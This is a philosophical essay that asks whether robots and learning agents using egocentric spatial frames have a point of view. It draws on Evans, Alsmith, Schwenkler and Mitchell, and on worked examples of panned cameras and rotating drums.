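# Egocentric spatial frames in artificial agents, and whether they amount to a point of view

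## Frames of reference, learning agents and three meanings of "point of view"

An egocentric spatial frame gives the locations of things relative to the perceiver, such as two metres ahead, a little to the left, or behind. Many robots use such frames, as do many computer programs that learn to move through real or simulated spaces. The laser scanner on a delivery robot measures distances from the scanner, and a program learning to cross a maze may receive only the few squares in front of it. People also perceive things as near or far and to their left or right, and philosophers have long treated this as part of having a point of view. This leaves open whether a machine that represents its surroundings this way also has a point of view, or only coordinates that happen to be centred on it.

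### Egocentric and allocentric frames

A frame of reference consists of an origin and a set of axes, and a location's coordinates give its distance from the origin along each axis. In an egocentric frame, the origin and axes are fixed to the agent or to a part of it, so the frame moves and turns with the agent. An allocentric frame is fixed to the surroundings and stays still when the agent moves. In *Reframing spatial frames of reference*, Ladyka-Wojcik and Barense use the example of a street, where knowing that the grocery store is on one's right is egocentric and knowing that the library is opposite the store is allocentric. They add that psychologists use both terms inconsistently, especially "allocentric". The definitions above depend only on what the frame is attached to and imply nothing about images, memory or consciousness.

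Converting between the two requires the agent's pose, meaning its position together with its orientation. Take a flat floor with map coordinates, the first number counting units east and the second units north. The agent stands at p with heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east. An object at x on the map then lies, relative to the agent, at

y = R(−θ)(x − p),

where R is a rotation. The subtraction moves the origin to the agent, and the rotation lines up the first axis with the direction the agent faces. The first number in y is the distance ahead and the second the distance to the left; negative values mean behind and to the right.

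If a robot is at (2,1) and a lamp is at (5,5), the lamp is 3 units east and 4 north of the robot. When the robot faces north, the lamp is 4 units ahead and 3 to the right. If the robot turns on the spot to face east, the lamp is 3 units ahead and 4 to the left. Both egocentric coordinates have changed, although the lamp has not moved and is still 5 units away. Subtracting the robot's position from the lamp's, without rotating the result, gives (3,4) in both cases. This description is centred on the robot but is not egocentric, because it does not turn with the robot. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, call it the "relative" format and distinguish it from the egocentric one.

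Egocentric coordinates need continual correction as the agent moves, as Meilinger and Vosgerau (2010) point out in *Putting Egocentric and Allocentric into Perspective*. The lamp's map coordinates need none. The robot can make the correction without a map. If it moves by d, expressed in its own frame, and then turns left through an angle α, the lamp's new egocentric coordinates are R(−α)(y − d). Suppose the north-facing robot drives 2 units forward and makes a quarter turn to the right. The lamp is now 3 units ahead and 2 to the left, and the robot can work this out from its own movements without ever having known its position on the map.

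Most robots have several egocentric frames at once, such as one for a camera on a swivelling mount, one for the wheelbase and one for the gripper. When the camera swings left, a lamp shifts right in the camera's frame but stays where it was relative to the wheels. The human brain similarly converts positions on the retina to positions relative to the head and then to the trunk. In *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, Gallagher (2025) draws on such facts to question the bodily "zero-point" from which, according to philosophers since Edmund Husserl, each person perceives. Gallagher looks for it as a place in the visual system, as a geometrical point and as something people experience, and finds no good candidate, because people have two eyes and two optic nerves, set in a head that turns on a body that bends. The argument counts against a single privileged point behind all perception,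 and it means that "the agent's frame" is shorthand for one frame among several. An engineer can still stipulate an origin for any of a robot's coordinate systems.

### Learning agents and what they observe

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its sensors or simulator, such as an image or a list of coordinates. Its policy, now usually a trained neural network, turns the agent's inputs and memory into an action. The environment changes in response, and the loop repeats.

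The reward is a number that scores what happens, for instance 1 when the robot reaches the lamp and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so training favors shorter routes. Neither the reward nor the training is inherently spatial, and the designer chooses whether the observation comes in map coordinates, egocentric coordinates or raw pixels.

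An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that affects what happens next. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The agent could see the same image of a door from many places, each requiring a different action. This problem is known as perceptual aliasing.

The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. At each step, the agent updates an internal state using the previous state, its last action and the new observation, and the policy acts on that state instead of the observation alone. An ideal memory would hold a probability for every possible state of the world given everything observed so far. For a lost robot, this would include a probability for every pose it might be in. Calculating these probabilities exactly is infeasible in most problems of interest, so researchers train networks to compress the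 past into a vector of internal activity, called a latent state, or to use a window of recent inputs.

### Three things "point of view" can mean

If a robot's camera looks out from the same spot and in the same direction as a security camera on a wall, the two cameras produce the same image. They share a geometric viewpoint, which is the place and direction from which a sensor takes in a scene. Any camera has one, so whether a robot has a point of view in this sense depends only on whether it has a camera.

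The robot may still use the image in a way that the security camera does not. If the lamp's position, 4 ahead and 3 to the right, steers the wheels or determines where the camera points next, the robot is a candidate for a functional perspective, which is an organisation that uses locations relative to the agent, as such, to guide the agent's perception and action. The qualification "as such" is needed because a representation can be centred on a body without being truly egocentric. Meilinger and Vosgerau credit this distinction to the philosopher John Campbell. In a merely body-centred representation, the body at the centre could in principle be any body and only "happens to be mine". The philosopher Gareth Evans explained the difference in terms of action, holding that terms such as "left" and "in front" get their meaning from their connections with what the subject does. Experiments and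 inspection of a machine's internals can bear on whether it has a functional perspective, because the question is about how the machine works.

A system has a further, experiential point of view if there is something it is like for that system to perceive from where it is. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, draw a related distinction between weak and strong first-person perspectives. The weak version is a "purely geometrical feature" of a model of reality that has a point of projection as its origin. A system has the strong version when it represents itself as directed at something, such as an object it perceives or a goal of its action. Even the weak version requires more than a camera has, because it includes a representation of the whole body, with the perspective originating inside it.

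On Blanke and Metzinger's account, the weak perspective is only one ingredient of the simplest conscious selfhood. The others are self-location, an experienced place in space and time, and identification with the body as a whole. They think agency is dispensable, and say that what constitutes this selfhood could in principle occur in an artificial system that cannot act. Anyone who thinks the experiential point of view is constituted by action has to reject that claim. The ingredients are also features of conscious experience, and a robot's stored estimate of its position, however accurate, is not obviously one of those.

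In an out-of-body experience, which doctors have linked to damage in the right temporo-parietal cortex, a person seems to see from a place outside the body, most often above it, though their eyes have stayed where they were. An experienced point of view can therefore differ from the geometric one, so it would be unsafe to infer the origin of any experienced point of view in a machine from the location of its sensors.

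*The differentiation of perspectival phenomena*, a commentary on research into bodily self-consciousness, draws a finer distinction between three forms of perspectival structure in experience: the origin of a sensory field, the centre of an egocentric frame on the body, and the focal point from which the visual scene streams outward during movement. A person may be consciously aware of such a point, or it may shape how things look without itself being experienced. Footage from a dashboard camera has geometrical counterparts of the sensory origin and the focal point, but the camera doesn't use either.

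So the three questions can have different answers for the same robot. Locating the sensor answers the geometric question. Answering the functional question requires evidence about how the robot works. Evidence about frames bears on the experiential question only if there is an argument connecting spatial organisation to experience.

### The bookkeeping objection

The choice of frame, taken alone, seems to make no difference to whether a robot has a point of view. When the pose is known, the formula above converts a map location into an egocentric one, and its inverse, x = p + R(θ)y, converts it back. A programmer could therefore replace every egocentric entry in a robot's memory with a map entry, insert the conversion wherever the rest of the program reads that memory, and leave the robot's movements exactly as they were. It is hard to see how this change could remove a point of view the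 robot already had, or how reversing it could supply one the robot lacked.

The formula also works for any object at p. A warehouse computer can list the location of every shelf relative to a forklift that is switched off. The list is egocentric in form, but the forklift makes no use of it. This is coordinate bookkeeping, which means storing locations relative to an agent when nothing else about the system makes them locations for that agent.

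The objection is sound within limits, but it assumes that the pose is available and that the conversion takes no computation. *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, by the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, defines two kinds of equivalence that help to separate these assumptions. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. They are computationally equivalent if a system can draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of computation. The objection establishes only informational equivalence, and only where the pose is known.

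Without the pose, the equivalence fails. A robot that registers the lamp 4 ahead and 3 to the right may be at (2,1) facing north, at (1,8) facing east, or at (8,9) facing south. It could be at any point on a circle of radius 5 around the lamp, with a different heading at each point. Simon's example of such one-way loss is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that can be seen in depth in two ways. Either three-dimensional reading determines the drawing, but the drawing is compatible with both. The robot could recover its pose from a second recognisable landmark with a known place on the map, or perhaps from a memory of earlier views.

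Tasks of this kind are standard in machine learning. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes mazes in which the agent starts at a random place, must reach a random goal, and observes only the 3-by-2 patch of squares in front of it. Across the benchmark, agents with a trainable memory did better than agents that acted on their observations alone, but worse than agents given more information about the environment's state. In the mazes, the gap between the agents with memory and those given more information cannot be attributed to the missing pose alone, because the goal's location is also hidden. The gap does show that an egocentric observation can differ from a map in more than notation, but not that the agent has a functional perspective, since the security camera's footage also lacks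 the pose.

The second assumption fails even when the pose is supplied. For Simon, defining a representation means specifying both how the information is organised and which operations on it are primitive, or fast. In one of his examples, a vertical line cuts a rectangle in half, a diagonal crosses the rectangle, and the problem is to determine whether the two lines meet inside it. The facts can be represented as propositions with axioms of geometry, as coordinates with rules for solving equations, or as a drawing. All three contain the answer, but most people would find it hardest to extract from the propositions and easiest from the drawing.

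Something similar holds for the robot. To turn towards the lamp from egocentric coordinates, it need only check the sign of the second number and turn left if it is positive, right if it is negative. To do the same from map coordinates and a pose, it must find the sign of

−(x₁ − p₁) sin θ + (x₂ − p₂) cos θ,

and a network that starts with no knowledge of geometry has to approximate those products and trigonometric functions from examples. For a different task the advantage reverses. Whether the lamp is in the northern half of the room takes one comparison on the map and a calculation from the egocentric side. Neither format is easier in general, but a given policy network on a given task may find one much easier than the other, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues did find that the frame affected the performance of simulated pedestrians that also received their global position and heading.

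The programmer in the objection kept the robot's behaviour constant by writing the conversion into the program. A network in training has no such conversion written in, so what it learns to do can depend on the frame it starts from. This makes the frame relevant to a functional perspective, but not sufficient for one. Even the steering rule just described, a single line of code, uses a location relative to the robot to guide the robot's movement. Whether it uses that location "as such" depends on what, besides the numbers, ties a spatial frame to a body.

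## What ties a spatial frame to a body: the arguments from action

Gareth Evans argued that action ties a spatial frame to a body. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he wrote that talk of egocentric space refers to a special way of representing space, not a special kind of space. This way of representing space is special because its terms are connected to the subject's actions. Hearing a sound on the left, for example, involves being ready to turn, point or step that way.

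*Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception* (Briscoe 2009) identifies two claims in the arguments from action. The first is that visual experience represents locations in a frame fixed to the perceiver. The second is that the link between this spatial content and bodily action is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what it is for the experience to have spatial content. Evans held that an animal has an egocentric space only if a complex network links what it perceives to how it behaves. A signal outside any such network would have no spatial significance for the animal, however well it correlated with where things are.

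The subject need not move. Grush, in *Skill and Spatial Content*, gives the example of a red light high in the visual field. It looks to be up there because seeing it cues certain skills, such as the eye movement that would bring it to the centre of gaze. It still looks to be up there if the person doesn't want to look at it or has paralysed eyes. But a correct answer about direction is not enough. Evans imagined someone who applies "to the left" to sounds by working only from the difference in their arrival times at the two ears, and thought the words might then have no spatial meaning for that person.

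Evans drew a conclusion about the senses from this account of direction: "There is only one egocentric space, because there is only one behavioural space." Hearing and touch both give directions in terms of turning, pointing and reaching. These are the same actions of the same body, so heard left and felt left are the same direction, and nobody has to learn to match them. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch could tell them apart by sight on first being able to see. Evans applied his idea to this question and answered yes, provided that the new sight is spatial at all.

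In *The structure of egocentric space*, Alsmith accepts Evans's conclusion but suspects that Evans reached it too quickly, partly because many people will reject the premise. Alsmith quotes the philosopher Dominic Gregory, who finds it "bizarre" to suppose that the directions of sights and sounds derive from apparent relations to action. A bell just sounds as if it is off to the left, and hearing it that way doesn't seem to involve anything about turning.

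Grush considers a similar objection using an imaginary subject called Hugh. From birth, Hugh wears goggles that show moving coloured shapes, and nothing Hugh does, not even an eye movement, affects what they show. Grush claims that Hugh would experience colours and brightnesses with no spatial arrangement, although it is natural to think that Hugh would see the shapes side by side, as if on a screen.

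Grush grants that sighted people can't imagine visual experience without spatial arrangement, but argues that this proves little. The sonic guide, a real device for blind people, sends out an inaudible tone and converts the echoes into audible sound, with higher pitch for greater distance and lower volume for weaker echoes. Someone who had worn one from birth would hear middle C at 35 decibels as an object of a certain size in a certain place, and could throw a dart at it. That person might be unable to imagine hearing the note without hearing it as located, yet most of us hear it that way through headphones. So our inability to imagine vision without space may only reflect how automatically vision cues our skills. I think the comparison only blocks an argument from imagination, and leaves open whether Hugh's experience would lack spatial arrangement.

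Brewer (1994) raises a different doubt in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*. A person can use the same representation of Oxford to work out which of several walkers will arrive first, or to find the way home past the supermarket. Using a representation differently therefore does not automatically change what it represents. Brewer was replying to John Campbell, but the point also bears on Evans. Perhaps the warehouse computer's list of shelf locations and a working forklift's memory have the same content, although only the forklift's memory steers anything. This would be a problem for Evans's theory of content. It matters less to whether the forklift has a functional perspective, since that question is about use.

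### Centring, anchoring and embedding

An egocentric frame can be connected to a body more or less closely. Alsmith calls a frame *centred* on an object when its zero-point falls inside the object and its axes line up with the object's main structures, such as its front and back. A frame may be centred on an object by pure coincidence. For example, the list of shelves around a switched-off forklift is centred on the forklift.

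A frame is *anchored* to a body or body part when the posture of that body or part causally fixes the frame. Alsmith illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Someone stands facing Buckingham Palace and looks straight at it, then turns their torso to the right while keeping their face towards the palace. The view has not changed, but the palace now seems off to one side. Turning the torso has changed what counts as straight ahead, so at least the left–right axis is anchored to the torso.

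A perspective can be centred on one body and anchored to another. P. F. Strawson imagined a subject with two bodies, where the location of the first determines where the subject sees from and the orientation of the second determines the direction of the line of sight. Something close to this happens when an operator wearing a headset turns their head and a camera on a distant robot turns to match.

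A frame is *embedded* in a body when its origin lies in the body and the body's posture determines its structure. In ordinary perception both conditions hold. Strawson's subject has no embedded perspective, and neither does the operator with the headset, at least in vision.

An egocentric frame is different from what Alsmith calls "limitation structure", the ways in which the senses' limits shape how things appear, including the boundaries of each sensory field. The position of the eyes and the shape of the head limit the human visual field, and a hammerhead shark's field has different boundaries. Hearing has no comparable horizontal boundary. A security camera also has a limitation structure, because its lens and mounting determine what it can record and how large things appear in the picture. An egocentric frame can extend beyond such limits. A robot whose camera covers 60° may store the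 location of a charging station directly behind it and drive there, even though the station is out of view until the robot turns.

Dokic (1997), in *La signification des expressions égocentriques*, asks whether orientation adds anything to ordinary spatial relations. I could describe a cup as a certain distance from this hand without identifying the hand as mine. My body would then be at the centre of the scene only in a geometrical sense, much like the forklift in the list. Inverting lenses seem to show that orientation does add something. When the psychologist George Stratton wore them in the 1890s, ceiling and floor changed places in his visual field while the visible distances between things stayed the same. Dokic replies that other relations did change, because the seen ceiling was now nearer to the felt feet than to the felt head. If so, the difference between up and down may still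 consist in relations between what is seen and where the body is felt to be, which a list of distances between visible objects leaves out.

### One object, two directions

The palace example raises a difficulty that Alsmith calls the problem of the unity of perspectival experience. Suppose a person's head is turned 30° to the right of their torso. An object midway between the directions the head and torso face is 15° to the right of the torso and 15° to the left of the head. It is both "to the right" and "to the left", but if the person has a single perspective, it cannot seem to be in both directions at once.

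Other senses add to the problem because they seem to involve several frames. A hand exploring an object has its own directions, such as thumbwards, and pushing a wardrobe into a corner may involve frames in both hands and both feet. Even hearing appears to use more than one origin. In a study that Alsmith describes, Neelon, Brungart and Simpson asked listeners to judge when sounds were in line with them. For sources near the midline, the judged lines met towards the front of the head, and for sources far to the side, they met between the ears. Alsmith considers five ways in which such frames might make up one perspective.

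Perhaps only one frame structures experience at any moment, and rapid alternation between frames gives the impression of several. Alsmith has no decisive argument against this switching account. It would fail if some experiences, perhaps that of the object between head and torso, needed two frames at once.

Another idea is that one sense sets the spatial frame for the others. Sukemiya, Nakamizo and Ono found that sighted people and people who lost their sight late judge the direction of sounds from a point near the midpoint between the eyes, whereas people blind from birth judge it from a point near the midpoint between the ears. Vision therefore seems to set the frame for hearing. But it can do so only where the visual and auditory fields overlap, which Alsmith estimates is at most a third of the 360° around the listener.

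Coordinate transformation has much better coverage. Briscoe describes how the brain could use its information about joint angles to convert a location from the eye's frame to the head's, then to the torso's and the hand's. Recordings from macaques show frames that move with body parts. Some cells respond both to touch on the forearm and to objects seen near it. When the arm moves, the region in which a visible object excites these cells moves too, even if the object's image stays at the same place on the retina. Alsmith accepts that such conversions happen but doubts that they are sufficient, because the brain might convert between pairs of frames as needed without relating all of them to one another.

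An ultimate anchor would solve that by converting everything into one master frame. The head is a candidate because it contains the eyes, the ears and the organs of balance, and the torso is another because it is the largest and least mobile part of the body. Alsmith sees no good way to choose between them and doubts that we need to. A head frame may suit one task and a torso frame another, so a system that can use either is better off than one limited to a single frame.

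Alsmith prefers an agentive account, on which the frames belong together because they all concern parts of the one body the subject acts with. Attention, transformation and a common anchor may still be among the mechanisms, but on this account their function is to let the subject act with that body.

The main argument for it is a thought experiment about a subject called Split, who sees from one virtual body, hears from a second and feels through a third. The three bodies move independently, though Split can place them all in exactly the same region of virtual space. Even then, the experience does not form a single perspective. If Split's sight, hearing and touch were connected to movement as directly as they seem to be in the human brain's handling of nearby space, every command would move all three bodies. But if one body saw something attractive and another heard something threatening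 in the same apparent direction, no single movement would be right for both. To act sensibly, Split would have to work out each body's situation separately. We don't have to do this, because we see, hear and feel from the same body that we move.

I find this convincing about Split, but less convincing as an argument that agency does the unifying, since Split's bodies also lack any stable relation to one another. Some factory arms pick up parts located by a camera on the ceiling. Once engineers have measured the camera's position relative to the base of the arm, the arm can reach for whatever the camera detects. The camera is not part of the arm and does not move with it, yet nothing in the arm's behaviour resembles Split's predicament. Alsmith could reply that the camera and the arm now form one body for the purposes of action. That seems reasonable, but it makes the boundaries of a robot's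 body depend on how its parts are controlled and measured rather than on how they are physically attached.

### How people judge when head and torso disagree

Alsmith, Ferrè and Longo (2017), in *Dissociating contributions of head and torso to spatial reference frames*, turned Peacocke's example into an experiment. Participants saw a person drawn from above, with the head turned 45° to the left or right of the torso. A ball appeared, and they judged whether it was to the person's left or right. When the ball was to the left of the head but to the right of the torso, or the reverse, their answer indicated which they were relying on.

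For each participant, the researchers estimated the direction at which "left" and "right" were equally likely answers. They measured how far this direction shifted when the head, or the torso, was turned to one side instead of the other. The two shifts add up to 90° by definition, so someone who judged left and right only by the torso would have a torso shift of 90° and a head shift of zero.

In the first experiment, with 20 people and 750 trials each, both the head and the torso influenced the judgements, but the torso had more influence. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the average shift divided by its spread across people) were about 1.9 for the torso and between 0.84 and 0.97 for the head. A second experiment, with 20 new participants, tested whether the torso had more influence because it was easier to see. Varying the contrast between the torso and the background made no detectable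 difference. Individuals differed, however, with some relying almost entirely on the head, a larger group almost entirely on the torso, and others on both.

Longo, Rajapakse and colleagues (2020), in *Shared contributions of the head and torso to spatial reference frames*, repeated the left–right task with 30 people and added judgements of "in front" and "behind". In the front–behind task, the average shift was 62.7° for the torso and 27.3° for the head. With the head turned 45°, the average boundary between front and behind would therefore be about 14° from where it would be if only the torso counted, and 31° from where it would be if only the head did. Participants who favoured the torso in one task tended to do so in the other (r = 0.74). When 20 of them returned at least four months later, their left–right weightings were much the same (r = 0.91). If these proportions carried over to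 the object between head and torso, the average participant would call it "to the right", as they would if they used the torso alone.

The results count against a single bodily origin that everybody uses. They don't rule out an ultimate anchor that differs from person to person, since some participants relied almost exclusively on one body part. They also don't show directly how things look to a person whose own head is turned. Participants judged a figure seen from above, so their answers may reflect only how they apply "left" and "right" to other people. Longo and colleagues knew of no first-person version of the experiment.

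### The panned camera

A robot with a swivelling camera can reproduce Peacocke's example exactly. Suppose the camera is panned 30° to the right and a target 4 metres away is at the centre of the image. The target is straight ahead in the camera's frame but 30° to the right relative to the chassis, the part that the wheels drive.

Write z for the target's coordinates in the camera's frame, c for the camera's position in the chassis frame and φ for the pan angle, measured anticlockwise. With coordinates ordered as before (ahead, then left), the target's coordinates relative to the chassis are

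y = c + R(φ)z.

Here z = (4, 0) and φ = −30°. If the camera pivots directly above the chassis's origin, then c = (0, 0) and y is about (3.5, −2), or 3.5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. Mounting the camera half a metre further forward would change the target's direction from 30° to about 27°, so the direction depends on the camera's offset as well as its angle.

The image does not contain the pan angle, so a target at the image centre looks the same whether the camera points straight ahead or off to the side. A controller that steers by the image alone will issue a command to drive straight on in both cases.

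Such a controller may reach the target anyway. If the camera stays locked at 30° and the controller keeps turning the robot to hold the target at the centre of the image, the robot always travels at 30° to the line between itself and the target. It spirals inwards, travelling 4/cos 30°, or about 4.6 metres (ignoring limits on how sharply it can turn near the end). With the camera locked at 90°, it would circle the target indefinitely. Reaching the target is therefore poor evidence that the controller locates things relative to the chassis, and the robot's first movement after the camera is panned is better evidence.

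The frame counts as anchored to the chassis only if the controller obtains the current pan angle, usually from a sensor in the joint, and applies it to each new sighting. The controller must also correct any stored location when the robot moves. If it used a constant offset of −30° instead, its answers would be right only while the camera stayed at that angle. The frame would then match the chassis by coincidence, which centring allows.

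Two interventions would reveal the difference. In one, the chassis turns 30° to the left while the camera turns the opposite way to stay on the target. The image stays the same, but a controller with a chassis-anchored frame should change its command from "straight on" to "turn right". In the other, the camera pans while the chassis and target stay still. The target slides across the image, but the steering command should not change. A controller that weighted both frames, as many participants did with head and torso, would give intermediate results.

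People who perceive through a camera also need to know where it is pointing. Some devices for blind users turn a video image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, users in the early experiments learned to perceive objects at a distance only if they controlled the camera themselves, and the others felt only meaningless stimulation. Some philosophers conclude that perceiving space requires learning how one's movements change one's sensations. A more modest explanation, which is enough for the panned-camera robot, is that the passive users couldn't work out the layout of the scene because they couldn't tell how the camera was moving.

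Under Alsmith's definition, it does not matter that a programmer wrote the transformation. The angle between camera and chassis systematically determines which direction in the image counts as ahead, and the definition sets no condition on how this came about, whether through evolution, training or an engineer.

Calculation can't be what disqualifies Evans's listener who works from arrival times, because the human auditory system also uses differences in arrival time. On Grush's reading, the perceptual state must put the subject in a position to exercise the relevant skills without further inference. The hand-coded robot therefore passes if the output of the transformation goes straight to the wheels, even though it gets that output by calculation. It fails if the same line of code only prints a bearing on an operator's screen. The printed bearing is just as firmly anchored to the chassis,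 but Evans's test also requires the system to act on the result.

A hand-coded transformation tends to be brittle. If the joint sensor slips by 10°, the robot will misplace every target by 10° until someone corrects the error. People who wear prisms that shift the visual scene sideways adapt, and on one leading explanation they do so by recalibrating their sense of posture, so that neck signals that used to mean "head straight" come to mean "head turned slightly". A robot could do something similar by learning the relation between its camera and chassis from its own movements. That would make the anchoring more reliable, but I don't think it would make it a different kind of relation.

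### What the action-based test admits

The test excludes the wall-mounted security camera, the list of shelves around an idle forklift and the bearing on the operator's screen. It admits the panned-camera robot. It should also admit the robot when its wheels are jammed, because the controller still has the capacity to steer by the location, even though it can't exercise it. Grush gives the same reason in the case of paralysed eyes. There is no obvious reason to exclude simulated agents, provided that their policies guide a simulated body by locations relative to it. Split's bodies are virtual, and Alsmith's argument about them depends on how perception connects with movement, not on what the bodies are made of.

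A solar panel that follows the sun is a more awkward case. It detects whether the sun is to the left or right of the direction it faces, and a motor turns it accordingly. If any use of a relative location to guide movement is enough for a functional perspective, the panel has one, and the notion begins to look too easy to satisfy.

Evans can partly answer this objection, because he required a complex network of connections, and Grush speaks of a battery of skills. A solar panel with one sensor driving one motor hardly has such a network. A robot that can use the same stored location to turn, brake, reach and re-aim its camera comes much closer to having one. The robot also has to solve a practical version of the unity problem, since the location must count as the same place for the camera, the gripper and the wheels. The panel doesn't face this problem, because it has a single frame and uses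 it for a single task. Still, neither Evans nor Grush says how many connections are enough, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary. A functional perspective is more plausibly a matter of degree, with the solar panel at or near the bottom of the scale.

Evans did not think that passing the test establishes experience. If it did, far too many systems would qualify. In a passage that Briscoe quotes, Evans says that evolution could have produced an organism with useful links between sensation and behaviour long before there was a conscious subject. According to *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, he also held that perceptual information amounts to experience only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. The panned-camera robot as described has no such system. A robot that passes its sightings to a language model for planning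 is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether language models apply concepts in the relevant sense.

Human vision gives another reason for caution. In their "two visual systems" hypothesis, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale propose that one brain pathway guides action using precise egocentric measurements and a separate one supports conscious seeing. If they are right, the closest human counterpart to the robot's chassis frame may operate outside awareness. Briscoe argues that the evidence is compatible with Evans's view, but only because the dependence runs in one direction. Visual awareness of space involves the possibility of intentional action, but visually guided action can occur without awareness. Even if Briscoe is right, we can't conclude anything about experience from the fact that a robot steers by egocentric locations.

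Some will think Evans's test also excludes too much. Blanke and Metzinger, who regard agency as dispensable for the simplest conscious selfhood, would not accept that a system must be able to act to have a perspective. Others will find the test too lenient even for systems that act, because the robot's steering rule has no term for the robot. "Thirty degrees right" means to the right of whatever chassis the wheels drive, and the controller can follow the rule without representing which thing in the room it is. Anyone who thinks a point of view requires *de se* content, which represents the subject as itself, will find Evans's test insufficient.

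## Whether a point of view must include a representation of oneself

The steering rule "thirty degrees right, so turn right" contains no term for the robot that follows it. Human vision may also leave out the perceiver. Philosophers disagree about whether visual experience presents a cup within reach as "in front" or as "in front of me". If human experience doesn't need the "me", its absence from a robot's representations is no reason to deny the robot a point of view.

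### In front, or in front of me

Schwenkler, in *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the ‘Point of View’*, introduces the dispute through the example of Vashti, a kidnapped woman whose captors remove her blindfold in an unfamiliar room. She judges that there is a lamp to her left and, because of the dust, that nobody uses the room much. The judgement about the room's use clearly goes beyond what she sees. The dispute is over whether her judgement that the lamp is to her left also does, or whether she can reach it just by taking her experience at face value.

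On what Schwenkler calls the Minimal View, that judgement goes beyond her experience too. The philosopher John Perry points out that he can see a cup and reach for it while his body is out of view, so no part of his visual experience is a perception of him. "To the left of" relates two things, but "to the left" can work as a one-place property, like "red", and John Campbell holds that vision needs only the one-place kind. Vashti's experience doesn't represent her position, though her position still affects whether the experience is accurate, since the lamp is to the left only from where she sits.

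Christopher Peacocke and Quassim Cassam hold the rival view, the Self-Location Thesis. On this view, visual experience can represent a door as being in front of me, even when I can't see any of my body. Such experience does not require the concept "I", so animals and infants could have it.

Mitchell's *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account* uses an example to explain the appeal of the Minimal View. Someone moving house lifts one end of a piece of furniture, finds it too heavy and drops it. Their brother then lifts it easily. Heaviness is therefore relative to the lifter, but the first person need not have felt it as heaviness-for-me, and "heavy" alone explains the dropping just as well. By the same reasoning, "in front" explains reaching for a cup as well as "in front of me" does, while assuming less.

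The dispute is about what conscious experience presents, not what information the brain processes. Whichever side is right, it wouldn't follow that a robot has experiences. The dispute matters here because human points of view are the ones we can be sure exist, and a feature they lack can't be necessary for having a point of view.

### The rotating drum

Schwenkler's argument against the Minimal View starts from vection, the illusion that one is moving. A person sits still inside a large drum with vertical stripes on its inner wall. When the drum begins to turn anticlockwise, the stripes drift from right to left, and at first the person sees that the drum is turning. Soon, however, the drum seems to be at rest and the person seems to be spinning clockwise inside it.

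The stripes move "from the right to the left" both before and after the switch, so one-place directions can't explain the change. A defender of the Minimal View might add that the drum looks as if it is moving before the switch and at rest afterwards. Schwenkler replies that the drum also looked at rest before it started, so the illusion would differ from that initial experience only in the drift of the stripes. But the accurate experience of the turning drum also includes that drift, so the illusion would contain no appearance of motion that the accurate experience lacked. This seems wrong, because in the illusion something new seems to be turning, which the person would report by saying "I am turning".

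A robot in the drum would face the same ambiguity. Let u be the rate at which the drum turns and v the rate at which the robot turns, both anticlockwise. From its camera, the robot can measure only the difference, u − v. If the stripes drift left at 30° per second, the drum may be turning anticlockwise at 30° while the robot is still, the robot may be turning clockwise at 30° while the drum is still, or the drum may be turning anticlockwise at 10° and the robot clockwise at 20°. The egocentric coordinates of the stripes change in the same way in all three cases, so the robot needs a further variable to represent the difference between them. This supports Schwenkler's claim that one-place directions leave something out, but it doesn't settle whether a value of v means "I am turning" or something less.

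Schwenkler considers several ways to avoid the conclusion. The difference can't be one of belief, because people still seem to spin when they know that only the drum is moving. Dizziness and other bodily feelings don't seem to explain it either, because concentrating on what one sees should then weaken the illusion, and it seems to strengthen it. Schwenkler grants that this is an empirical claim that could be false. The difference also can't be a raw sensation of movement across the visual field, since that occurs before and after the switch. Saying that "something" seems to spin is too vague, because that would also describe watching a dancer.

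A last possibility is that the point of view itself seems to spin. Schwenkler objects that perception presents things in the world, whereas a point of view belongs to the structure of experience. This objection is less decisive than the others, and Mitchell's alternative starts from an idea close to the one Schwenkler rejects.

### "Here" in place of "me"

Mitchell agrees that one-place directions can't account for the drum, and thinks they already fail in a simpler case, where a golfer stands still while a ball flies towards them. "Moving towards" requires something that the ball is moving towards, and the natural candidate is "me". "Approaching" on its own would also fit a ball approaching the green, and "moving towards somewhere" would give the golfer no reason to duck.

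According to Mitchell, "here" can fill this role as well as "me" can. The experience contains a more basic counterpart of the concept "here", which picks out the area around the perceiver without representing it as the perceiver's own location. If a ball is moving towards here, moving to the left of here is a sensible response. Using "me" would add a capacity for self-representation that isn't needed to explain why the golfer ducks.

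Campbell could resist even this much. Suppose a robot tracks a ball coming straight at it, and the ball's coordinates at one-second intervals, in metres from the robot, are (6, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0). A program can detect the danger from the falling distance alone, without any entry for the robot's own position. To detect that a ball is nearing another robot at (6, 4), it would have to subtract that robot's coordinates from the ball's. "Getting nearer" can therefore be a one-place property, as "to the left" is. The English phrase is ambiguous, but so is "to the left", which could mean to the left of the green. Mitchell also maintains that the experience itself seems to involve two places, and no calculation about robots can refute that.

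For the drum, Mitchell proposes that the surroundings first seem to spin relative to here, and that here then seems to spin relative to the surroundings. Schwenkler had already dismissed "here is moving" as nonsense, because "here" refers to a new place when one moves. Mitchell replies that here can seem to spin even if the place it refers to can't. This would probably puzzle an engineer less than a philosopher, because the origin and axes of one frame can move relative to another, and the robot's pose on a map records that movement.

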